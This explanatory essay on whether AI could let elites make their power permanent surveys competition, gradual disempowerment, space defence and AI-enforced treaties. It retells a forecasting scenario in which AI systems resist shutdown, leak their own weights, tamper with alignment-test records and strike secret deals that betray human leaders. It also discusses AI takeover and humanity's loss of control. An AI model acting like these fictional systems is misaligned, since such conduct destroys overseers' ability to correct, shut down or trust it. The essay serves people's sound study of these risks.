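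Immortality alone would do little to make a ruler's control permanent. A ruler who never aged but had a 5% chance of losing power each year would last 20 years on average and would have a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the total yearly risk of losing power would have to be below about one in 1.4 million.

The reply about ageing itself still works fairly well when elites have rivals. Medicine might stop people ageing, AI systems don't age, and an enemy can't change that. However, a rival's army could search for every copy of a ruler's AI.

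New technology can change which values succeed. Agriculture brought people together in large groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more accepting of it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such changes to stop at technological maturity, when every major technology has been invented. Before then, they argue, a dominant coalition with any number of loyal AI systems would not lose to a weak faction just because an invention suited the faction's values. They accept that a small advantage can be decisive when coalitions start out roughly equal, and rival elites may well be in that position.

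In another reply, they expect an AI system's values to limit its behaviour much less than a person's do, which could still protect rivals. One elite might want cathedrals and another racetracks, but both could order their machines to build power stations first. If AI served every goal equally well, new technology would not tend to favour one elite's goals over the other's.

Coups and revolutions succeed either because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, or despite resistance from the regime's supporters. Loyal machines would not join in or stand aside, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that overcoming the resistance would be implausible against a regime far stronger than its population. A foreign rival could make it more plausible by giving rebels weapons, capable AI or a place to hide.

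Karnofsky adds other causes of change, including new generations replacing old ones and governments' limited ability to see what is happening. Technology could greatly reduce both. In Karnofsky's extreme example, the rulers of a society of digital people (minds that run as software) could watch and control everything through the servers. But even complete control at home would not stop an attack from outside. Karnofsky singles out competition between societies as the cause of instability that technology seems least likely to remove.

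### Hanson on competition and drift

The economist Robin Hanson has argued this for decades. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he describes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any deviation from them. Or, with nobody in charge, competition might continue until the fittest values had become the most common.

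MacAskill's book relied partly on the fact that AGI could be immortal. Hanson replies that immortality produces neither a takeover nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it changes and, as programmers say, rots. Hanson also doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning could not change.

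These comparisons apply less well to a dominant institution that resets its AI systems and tests their loyalty. Firms change largely because new people join and because customers and competitors force them to. Software rots largely because the systems around it change. An institution that controlled its whole environment could prevent most of this, but an elite with rivals controls only part of its environment, so Hanson's examples fit it much better.

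Hanson also separates changes in what agents value from changes in how much influence they have. Error correction might preserve every AI system's goals perfectly without preserving the balance of power between systems with different goals. Suppose that two elites start with equal economies and one grows 1% a year faster than the other. Even if neither's goals change, the slower one's share of the total falls from a half to 27% after a century and to less than 1% after five centuries. One planet may not have room for growth to continue that long, but a much shorter period of unequal growth could decide a war.

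Hanson argues that the only scenario MacAskill offers that could plausibly produce a permanent ruler is "foom", in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes everyone else, and he thinks this is unlikely. He estimates that even a power that held the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That would rule out "forever", but a billion years is far longer than the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require for lock-in.

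Hanson doesn't claim that lock-in is impossible. Competition might make values converge in the long run, and Hanson guesses that this would happen much faster if people gave a central body the power to regulate competition. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to protect a long period of moral reflection, but Hanson objects that such institutions could themselves fix everyone's values. Rival elites would run the same risk if they ended their contest by setting up a common enforcer.

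Hanson had earlier criticised Karnofsky's essays for neglecting competition, which led to a short exchange in the comments on Hanson's blog. By Karnofsky's account, the criticism implies a world whose population grows until nearly everyone must work constantly to survive. Karnofsky accepts that competition might continue indefinitely but gives three reasons why it might not. The first developer of very advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and promise to stay out of one another's territory. Settlements in space might also be easier to defend than to attack.

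Karnofsky also points out that a society that doesn't want lock-in can change its mind later, while one that does want it might need only a few years in power to make it permanent. If, for example, there were a 0.1% chance each year of a war that left one elite in charge of everything, the rivalry would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. But the winner would no longer face the rivals who had made its position insecure. The claim that every rivalry ends is therefore much weaker than the claim that no elite's control lasts, and the historical record mostly supports the weaker claim.

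In the Forethought essay, MacAskill responds to the sceptical view that nothing anyone does now will have permanent effects, and takes an intermediate position. He expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover. On that estimate, a good deal could become fixed within decades, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

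### Selection in space

If elites spread to other stars, distance would make it hard for any of them to control its own colonists. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonisation in which small craft called seeds reach stars, grow into colonies and send out more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies make their own decisions, and that nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it, so the first seed to arrive gets the star.

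The important quantity is the number of successful new colonies that each colony produces. At the very front of the wave, where nearly all the stars are free, this is

*G* = *N* / *A*

where *N* is the number of seeds that a colony launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey on average. Suppose that a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives. Then *G* is 10. Some colonies could launch earlier, with fewer resources and fewer seeds, and still more than replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead of everyone else and become the new front. Others could then beat them in the same way, until *G* had fallen to 1 and nobody could go any faster without dying out.

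After enough generations, the colonists at the front are those who travel at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever the founders wanted. A colony that stops to build a monument to its founder falls behind. Hanson concludes that such a wave would leave few colonists far behind the front and might leave vast resources unused across large regions.

Policing could not easily solve the problem. In a mailing-list exchange with the programmer Wei Dai, Hanson (1998, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*) argued that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai asked whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors fairly undisturbed. Hanson doubted they would stay undisturbed for very long, but said it would take a model to find out. The answer matters a great deal to an elite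 because most of what it owned would eventually lie behind the wave.

The selection effect also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection can occur over many generations. If each craft travelled a very long way before settling, there would be few generations and much less selection. The paper allows that competition within a civilisation might still push it towards faster strategies.

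Selection for speed also doesn't necessarily favor particular final goals. Colonists who wanted to build monuments could launch their fastest seeds first and build afterwards, as long as they lost little by the delay. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that every expedition could carry an exact copy of the original values, along with a procedure for settling any differences when two colonies met again. If that worked, Hanson's assumption that values vary or change would be false, although different elites could still race one another.

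In Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The researcher Guive Assadi, interviewed on the Hear This Idea podcast (*Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*), discusses three things that might prevent a future shaped by evolution: a world government, strong global coordination and an advantage for defenders. Any of these could also help an elite survive.

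### How owners could lose control of their machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose control of AI without any plot by the machines or sudden jump in their abilities. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve human interests moderately well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But these systems have also always needed human workers, soldiers and audiences, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more.

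Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and most consumers get their money from work. Once AI does that work better and more cheaply, companies have a strong reason to let it make the decisions too. If two shipping firms use the same AI system, but one has a manager approve every contract and the other lets the system sign contracts itself, the second firm will be faster and cheaper. It will win customers and investment until the first firm copies it or closes. People and firms that expect this shift also invest less in human skills, which makes the machines harder to do without.

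Governments face similar pressure from one another, because a country that relies on human officers and officials may fall behind one that gives AI more power. Culture has always depended on people to carry its ideas, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit no longer applies if AI systems can create, spread and consume ideas by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a mostly harmless early example, the volatile persona "Sydney" that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

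People might try to use one of these systems to repair another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and share out the money. But its citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them, and the companies could spend some of their profits on influencing the state. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, energy or land.

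Most of this argument is about ordinary people, and an elite might welcome much of it. Extending it to the elite requires a further argument, because owners don't get their power from their own labour. They rely on the law, on people or machines that follow their orders, and on knowing what is going on. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that humans could oversee AI labour, given its speed, scale and complexity. An owner who spent one minute on each decision could review 480 in an eight-hour day, or about one in 2,000 if the owner's AI systems made a million decisions a day. Other AI systems could check the rest, but the owner would then depend on those systems.

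An elite would lose its rule if it merely lost power relative to others. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the old sources of wealth did not give landowners control of the new ones. The example shows that capital can fail to protect its owners, but not that machines will replace them, since the aristocrats lost to other people.

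Delegating also doesn't always mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats deference to an AI as harmless unless it leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. By that standard, a ruler who lets AI run the railways may lose nothing, but one whose AI advisers supply both the facts and the preferences is in trouble. The study links this to *Gradual Disempowerment* by considering teams of humans and AI systems whose work no longer reflects human values but is efficient enough to displace human-only teams.

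The disagreement with *AGI and Lock-in* is partly about what loyal AI would do. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems is not enough, because each could do its own job while the whole economy drifted away from what people wanted. That is plausible if an owner's systems have narrow goals, such as raising a factory's output. A system that pursued everything the owner wanted would have reason to warn that the owner was losing control. But if regaining control meant slower decisions, the owner might have to choose between doing so and keeping up with a rival.

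A ruler without rivals could accept the slower decisions. Kulveit and colleagues say that limits on the influence of AI would be much less effective if some countries rejected them. Their argument, like Hanson's, therefore depends largely on competition, though a ruler without rivals might still hand over decisions for convenience or because they trusted bad advice.

### Property and bargaining power

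A property right is an entry in a database that a state or other armed body is willing to enforce. A superintelligence stronger than every state would not have to respect it. The system might not even need to break the law, since it could probably persuade its owners to sign everything away. Several superintelligent systems might respect one another's claims to avoid fighting, but that gives them no reason to respect human claims. Some people expect shares in AI companies to be worth moons or even galaxies one day, which assumes that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence.

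The conclusion is strongest for misaligned systems, but alignment doesn't protect every owner either. A system aligned with humanity as a whole might not preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built. A system that served only a chief executive might help that person ignore the board and the shareholders. The ability to command the machines, rather than share ownership, would make someone part of a secure elite.

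However, companies may keep training AI to obey the law, serve its users and defer to an authorised board. The politicians and executives in charge during the transition would mostly be rich people with an interest in preserving the existing order, and events might move too fast for anyone to replace it. Property could then survive because the people and AI systems with power still supported it. This account is reasonable, but it depends on alignment succeeding.

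Competition among AI systems might seem to offer people some protection, since the systems could bid for human help. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) shows the limits of this in a formal model. Several AI systems that care nothing for humans compete to work with the human population, which can work with only one. The winner has productivity κ, and the others have κθ, where θ is the fraction of that productivity they can reach without human help. If humans receive a share *x* of what the winner produces, the winner keeps κ(1 − *x*). It gains from the deal only if this is more than κθ, so bidding can raise the human share no higher than

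*x* = 1 − θ

If AI systems can do only 60% as well without people as with them, people can get at most 40% of what they produce together. If the systems can do 99% as well, people can get at most 1%. Having more elites bid for people's cooperation does not change this, because the value of that cooperation falls to zero as the systems stop needing it.

In an extension of the model, AI systems care about humans to different degrees. If just one system with some resources cares too little, the human share falls to a threshold or below in finite time. The model treats humans as a single population, so it can't show how a small elite would fare against everyone else. It does show that an elite with nothing to offer its AI systems could not rely on competition between them, and would need systems that obeyed it or cared about it.

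### Criticisms of gradual disempowerment

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted AI progress. A war, a financial crash or a political revolt might stop that progress while people still held important jobs. This is a serious objection to forecasts of how the process would unfold, but it has less force in scenarios where elites already have fully automated economies, because the progress in doubt has already happened.

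A different criticism is that owners have no natural inclination to let an AI use a company's assets for its private goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses this point when considering whether its proposed "A-corps", legal companies that AI systems would run and humans would own, would speed up disempowerment. But it concedes that an owner might rationally give a successful AI a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the assets as it liked.

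Such payments could eventually transfer most of an owner's wealth. If an owner gave the AI 1% of the remaining assets each year and both invested equally well, the owner would hold 37% of the combined total after a century. Competition might push the rate up if better-paid systems performed better. An aligned AI wouldn't need a salary, so the size of the problem again depends on the systems' goals.

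*Liberalism Forever* (2026) recommends adapting existing liberal institutions for the far future rather than creating radical new ones. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest fairly familiar measures, such as taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight, but they expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. They argue that liberal institutions have worked partly because states needed their citizens, so an adapted version would need another source of strength. Where an elite already commands an automated army, that source would have to be something the elite could not overrule.

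*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a mechanism but doesn't measure its rate or estimate how likely the outcome is. It quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. Critch places most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is his own judgement, and it concerns all of humanity, not just an elite.

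### What could replace a fallen elite

If Hanson's argument is right, an elite falls because somebody else outgrows or defeats it. The successor might be another small group, a broader government or a mixture of powers, and the long-run future could remain open for as long as such changes continued. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the elite loses power along with the rest of humanity, which Kulveit and colleagues think would be effectively irreversible.

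AI systems that had displaced their owners could use the stabilising methods that *AGI and Lock-in* describes for a human ruler, such as stored goals and constant testing. They would not need to work out how to keep humans in charge. A single system, or several with a lasting agreement, might then permanently shape the future around goals that no elite had chosen.

AI systems might also go on competing, with one set replacing another for millions of years. Whether that counts as lock-in depends on which feature of the future is meant. The values of the most powerful systems would keep changing, but humans could remain without a say throughout. That exclusion would meet Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in if human control had been a real possibility beforehand and had almost no chance afterwards.

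Competition might also lead to a kind of world that was foreseeable from the start, even though the elites that lost would be gone. Karnofsky describes a future in which digital beings control everything about their surroundings except the threat of attack by others. The hardest-working and most aggressive of them might then fill most of the galaxy and do little except seek more resources. Karnofsky distinguishes this future from one in which governments lock in whatever they choose, and from a truly dynamic one, which people might have to take deliberate steps to protect.

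## The view that a divided order could become permanent

The long-run future could also become fixed without any elite winning. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of independent groups that send colonists in different directions and can never all coordinate again. Suppose three rival elites launch their first ships in the same decade, at 80% of the speed of light. While all three still live in the solar system, they could merge, agree on common rules or conquer one another. A thousand years after launch, colonists on opposite sides of the Sun might be 1,600 light-years apart. A proposal would take at least 1,600 years to arrive, and the reply would take at least as long. Even if most colonies wanted a common government, it would have little power over distant colonies that refused.

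Nobody has to intend this outcome. It ends the chance of a single order for all life from Earth, but leaves open who rules each colony and what they want. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast suggested that people might want to settle some rules for all their descendants while everyone still lives close together.

For the division to last, something would have to stop each elite from taking the others' territory. Distance alone would not be enough, since a ship that can carry settlers can also carry an army. Defence might be easier than attack. If it isn't, fear of retaliation might keep the peace, or the rivals might build an AI system to enforce it.

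### Attack and defence in space

Defence-dominance means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking it, so a weaker power can keep its land against a stronger one. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that the balance of power could become stable if this were still true once every major technology existed. The larger the defenders' advantage, the more unequal the powers could be. If attackers needed ten times the resources of defenders, an elite with a fifth of all resources could hold out against everyone else combined, who would have four times as much, but an elite with a twentieth could not, because the others would have nineteen times as much.

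MacAskill points out that such advantages have always been temporary on Earth. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways past them. In orbit, attackers may already have the advantage. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), an article in the military journal *Æther*, argues that advances in weapons, in moving supplies through space and in tracking objects there all favour whoever strikes first. But that article is about today's armed forces, while the argument for defence concerns rivals at different stars or in different galaxies.

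*Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an argument that invasion takes a lot of resources because the invading ship has to stop when it arrives. A launcher at home can get the ship up to speed, but nothing at the destination will slow it down, so the ship must carry braking fuel, and the launcher must accelerate that fuel too.

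The mass a probe needs at launch in order to stop at its destination depends on its engine. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates this mass for peaceful settlers, whose probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and build an industry from local materials. With a fusion rocket, the probe must weigh nearly 14 tonnes at launch to stop from 80% of light speed. With an antimatter rocket, it could weigh only 3.2 kilograms and stop from 99% of light speed. A better engine could therefore remove much of the defender's advantage.

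The first settlers have to brake too, but they arrive at an unoccupied star and can use its planets and energy to build defences. Anyone who comes later has to bring an invasion force across the same distance.

An attacker who only wants to destroy can skip the braking and fire a projectile at nearly the speed of light. If it comes from *d* light-years away at a fraction *β* of light speed, the defender sees the launch after *d* years and the projectile arrives after *d*/*β*. The warning time in years is therefore

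*d* (1/*β* − 1)

A defender would have 25 years of warning before a projectile launched from 100 light-years away arrived at 80% of light speed, and about one year if it travelled at 99%. If it came from the nearest star at 99%, the warning would be about two weeks. These figures assume that the defender notices the launch.

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the beam itself. But nobody can steer a beam after firing it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a laser in the Andromeda galaxy aimed at the Milky Way. The attacker sees targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to reach them. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat or fleet that keeps changing course could be almost anywhere. Aiming is also uncertain over shorter distances, though less so. Between the Sun and the nearest star, the two delays add up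 to about eight and a half years, in which time a habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second could end up 270,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it.

Planets and very large structures can't dodge attacks. If the most productive way to use a star were to surround it with fragile mirrors, an elite might have to choose between a rich economy and a safe one. A weapon that could blow up a star would also favour attackers, though nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. Distance would give rivals in the same solar system little protection, since light travels from the Sun to the Earth in about eight minutes. Messages, unlike spacecraft, need no fuel to slow down when they arrive. If a colony takes orders from home by radio, an enemy could forge those orders, and a successful hack could capture the colony intact.

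So the defender's advantage seems plausible for scattered, mobile defenders many light-years from their enemies, and doubtful for rivals who share a planet. The physics is also still rough. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay on war in a fully settled universe, opens by warning that its author is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points.

### Why the first division might last

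If defenders have a strong advantage at every star, whoever gets a star first can keep it. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill concludes that the first division of star systems could last indefinitely. Owners might later sell some stars or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. If stars went to whoever claimed them first, the groups with the most power when settlement began would end up with nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Officials could instead follow some principle of fairness, but the effects of a bad principle would last just as long. In each case the division would persist by default, because owners would only have to stay alive or leave their stars to heirs.

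This could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technology. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an automated project that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines mine the planet and turn half of it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which beam back power to speed up the mining. On their assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

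The collectors could then power launchers. At 80% of light speed, fusion-braked probes could reach about 760 million galaxies, though some would travel for billions of years. Launching two probes to each galaxy would take six hours of the collectors' output, assuming each probe carries a 30-gram machine. With a 500-tonne machine, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit, the same launch would take 11,400 years of output.

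They also expect probes to fly directly to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star. Nearly every reachable star would then be two or three generations of machines from home, too few for much of the selection among colonists that Hanson describes.

The first elite to launch could still be overtaken, however. Suppose one elite sends probes at 80% of light speed and a rival follows a century later at 99%. The rival's probes would arrive first at every star more than about 420 light-years away, which includes almost all of the Milky Way and everything beyond it. The first division could become final only once the elites launched at close to the highest speed anyone would ever reach.

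The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, but too slowly to force anyone to hurry. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of what people could still reach, so a delay of a million years would lose 0.02%. A single world government could spend that long deciding how to share out the stars, whereas an elite with rivals would have to worry that a rival would leave first.

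A divided order may never form if one elite pulls far ahead before anyone settles space. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could turn a temporary lead into lasting superiority by seizing the solar system's unowned resources.

Because the expansion of space is speeding up, separate groups of galaxies will eventually lose all contact with one another. Ord estimates that this will happen in about 150 billion years, more than ten times the present age of the universe. People could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies today, but by then those living in the Milky Way could affect only the 55 that gravity holds together in the Local Group. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution that dominated such a group at that time would never face outside interference again.

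This isolation would protect elites only from rivals in other galaxy groups. Gravity would keep two elites in the Local Group within reach of each other. Even neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of rounds of messages before losing contact, which leaves plenty of time for an ideology or a war to spread. Ord's dates also assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, but he notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

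### Deterrence

Even where attack is easier than defence, rivals might leave one another alone because each could retaliate. Deterrence can work without a treaty or trust, but only if an elite could strike back after a surprise attack and would know who had attacked, and if the attacker would care about the consequences.

Even a small yearly chance of war adds up, especially when there are many rivals. Suppose that any two elites have a 1 in 10,000 chance of going to war in a given year. Two elites would then have an even chance of staying at peace for about 6,900 years. Ten elites form 45 pairs, so they would have an even chance of avoiding any war among them for only about 150 years.

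Faster technology could make each year more dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a version of the past century that runs ten times as fast, with more than one nuclear close call a year. In this version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a very different and much riskier course. Automated forces could react in time, but peace would then depend on each side's machines interpreting the other's movements correctly.

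A war wouldn't necessarily end the division. The survivors might each keep some territory, or new elites might replace the old ones. Only an outright victory would put everything under one ruler.

Deterrence can also fail without any mistake, when one side expects the balance of power to shift against it. Suppose two elites are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of everything they own. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining four-fifths, so fighting is worth 40% of the total to each, and both would prefer to split everything equally. But suppose one is about to make a breakthrough that would raise its chance of winning to 90%. Fighting would then be worth 72% to that elite, so it would accept no less in a settlement, leaving its rival with at most 28%. The rival does better by attacking before the breakthrough, while fighting is still worth 40%.

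The stronger elite might sincerely promise to keep to the equal split, but that promise is worth little if nothing will make it keep the promise after the breakthrough. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### Treaties that nobody could leave

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speculate that AI could solve the problem. Two sides that disagree about a lot but can settle on a compromise could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold it, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. In the example, the equal split would survive the breakthrough because the stronger elite could no longer order its army to take more.

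In the Forethought essay, MacAskill applies the same idea to countries. All the AI systems and robots that do police or military work on both sides would have to be aligned with the treaty, and each side would have to be able to verify this about the other. He thinks this would be possible in principle if people learned to read an AGI's goals from its internal workings.

That is a harder test than a single ruler faces. A ruler checks systems built by loyal engineers, but each party to a treaty would have to find any back door that the other side's engineers had hidden in the enforcer. Both would also need to know that the other had no secret factories or chips, because an enforcer can't restrain an army hidden from it. Today's transparency tools are far too weak for anyone to carry out such an inspection yet.

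The treaty would also have to bind the settlers. An enforcer on Earth could not police a colony 1,000 light-years away, so each expedition would have to carry a copy of the enforcer, and the parties would need to inspect the ships before they left.

Elites might agree more easily before they know who will come out ahead, since each would have reason to insure itself against losing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people start on them before the intelligence explosion.

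Treaties enforced in this way need not be permanent. MacAskill expects that some would appeal to both sides simply because they would avoid war or economic conflict, and those might last only a few decades. But an end date would bring back the commitment problem, because whichever side expected to be weaker by then might prefer to fight before the treaty ended.

An enforcer that nobody could overrule would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if it only guarded borders. The elites would still form a divided order, since none would rule the others. But each would have given up control of its own armed forces in some circumstances, and a flaw in the enforcer would affect them all.

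### A scenario that ends in a division

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a detailed story about such a treaty. The story is a variant of *AI 2027*, the forecasting group's earlier scenario, and most of the bargaining is between AI systems with goals of their own.

In 2027 the fictional American company OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that secretly works against its makers. Agent-4 expects them to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy allies with China's leading system, later renamed Deep-2, which is also misaligned. When the US president orders Agent-4 shut down, it publishes its own weights and offers its help to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen start using it, and many put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. The United States meanwhile gives most of OpenBrain's computing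 power to a rival company, whose system, Elara-3, is aligned.

An Iranian drone swarm then hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war if the United States keeps improving its AI. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they know that Elara-3 will soon be far ahead of them. They offer Elara-3 a deal in which it gets the Earth and the three divide the rest of the universe, with 50% for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4 and 25% for Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies.

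The weaker side therefore gets three-quarters of space. It can demand this because it could kill a great many people even if it lost, and because Elara-3, like the humans it represents, would rather have a guaranteed quarter than gamble for everything.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 had been able to trust each other because neither could seize power alone. They cannot trust Elara-3 in the same way, because it might soon be strong enough to destroy them both. So the three design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms-control treaty between countries and, secretly, the three designers' own division of space. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making the new chips that can run only Consensus-1 will take nearly a year.

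Until those chips are ready, the countries rely on cruder checks. They switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. Foreign inspectors move into the data centres. Intelligence agencies search for hidden chips and hope these make up less than 5% of the total, though even 5% would equal half the computing power still running legally. The countries later replace the cut cables with devices that show what each server is doing, and by the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips.

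The division holds over the following decades. Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave to remake other planets, and a world government led by the United States replaces China's rulers, who find out too late that their own AI gave them up in a deal.

The AI Futures Project scenario's writer chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model, and thinks it just as plausible that the deal collapses into a world war. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, found the sequence of crisis and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The writer also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations' interests. Both ran into problems, but the writer could not tell whether such endings would be hard to reach in reality or were just hard to imagine.

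One commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove how dangerous they are to get a good deal, but also hide the weapons that make them dangerous. The same commenter asked why other countries would sign a treaty when they don't know how it will be enforced and can't see why the United States is giving up its lead. Another argued that the human committee in charge could only approve decisions it had no way to check.

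The story itself gives a reason to doubt the verification. Before the crisis, Elara-3 and Agent-4 spend a week running hundreds of tests on each other's alignment. Elara-3 reaches the right answer, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts enough suspicion on Elara-3 that the human scientists can't be sure which to believe.

### If the contenders were human

Human elites would find it harder to divide things up than the AIs Agent-4 and Deep-2, because they would probably all want the Earth. The AIs care so little about the Earth that they lose almost nothing by giving it away. Two human rulers might both insist on the same capital city, and neither would accept a distant galaxy in exchange.

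Humans would have other reasons to settle. Most people want to stay alive, and a ruler who already owns a thousand star systems may gain little from another thousand. In the scenario, the two misaligned systems keep wanting more and care less than people do about being destroyed, which is part of why Elara-3 takes their threats seriously. Rulers who were easily satisfied and afraid of dying would gain less from war and would find it harder to convince anyone that they would start one.

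The hardest part for rival elites might be trusting the enforcer. In the story, the three AI systems trust Consensus-1 because they understand its design. The human leaders who rely on it don't understand it, and some of them lose their countries. A human elite would have to ask its own AI whether the enforcer was safe. It could believe the answer if alignment were reliable, as most scenarios about elites assume. Otherwise, the rivals' AI systems might make their own deal, as they do in the story.

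### Fixed borders and changing values

An important objection to calling such an order permanent is that a border can stay in place while everything behind it changes. Suppose two elites each take half of the reachable galaxies and no ship ever crosses the line. After a million years, one half might belong to people or machines whose values its founder would have hated. Ord suggests that a civilisation's values could drift so far that one might say a new civilisation had replaced it. MacAskill says in the Forethought essay that which values persist matters much more than which individual or regime does.

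A secure border would remove some of the causes of change inside it, though the objection is right that it would guarantee very little about what happens there. Nobody could impose new values by conquest, and an elite that no longer feared its rivals could take the time to use the slow, careful methods that *AGI and Lock-in* recommends for keeping AI systems loyal. It might also stop developing new AI. To stop safely, it would need defences that could withstand every weapon its rivals might later invent, or a treaty that kept them from inventing new ones.

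The freedom left within each region would depend on what kept the peace. If stars were hard to attack, each elite could rule its own region as it liked, and regions could change in different ways. A treaty would constrain each region much more, because its enforcer would have to inspect the chips, supervise the armies and perhaps restrict research. In the scenario, Consensus-1 limits how fast anyone may improve AI, and that limit would apply in every region, even where later inhabitants wanted to abolish it.

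## The view that states, competition and cheap AI would keep power spread

The views described so far assume a world in which a few people already control automated economies and armies. There is a serious case that such a world will never exist. Competitors can match leading AI systems within months, most organisations take years to rebuild their work around a new technology, and governments can overrule AI companies. People who make these arguments mostly write about prices, jobs and regulation, not permanent rule. But if they are right, a company like Apex would never gain a lead big enough to turn into political power.

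### What a natural monopoly requires

Some legal scholars and economists expect power to concentrate instead. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, although they saw intense competition among less capable models.

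A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two could. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, the condition is

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the amounts that two separate firms would produce. High fixed costs and low running costs can bring this about. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither owner would ever recover the cost of building. AI looks similar, because training a leading model is expensive and answering one more question with it is cheap.

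Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost keeps competitors out only if it is large compared with demand. They estimate that training a model like GPT-5 costs perhaps $1 billion and running it for OpenAI's users costs around $5 billion, against yearly revenue of more than $10 billion. One firm could then serve these users for $6 billion, while two firms sharing them would spend $7 billion. AI may therefore still meet the strict definition, because a second training run always adds to the total cost, but the extra $1 billion is small enough for the market to support both firms.

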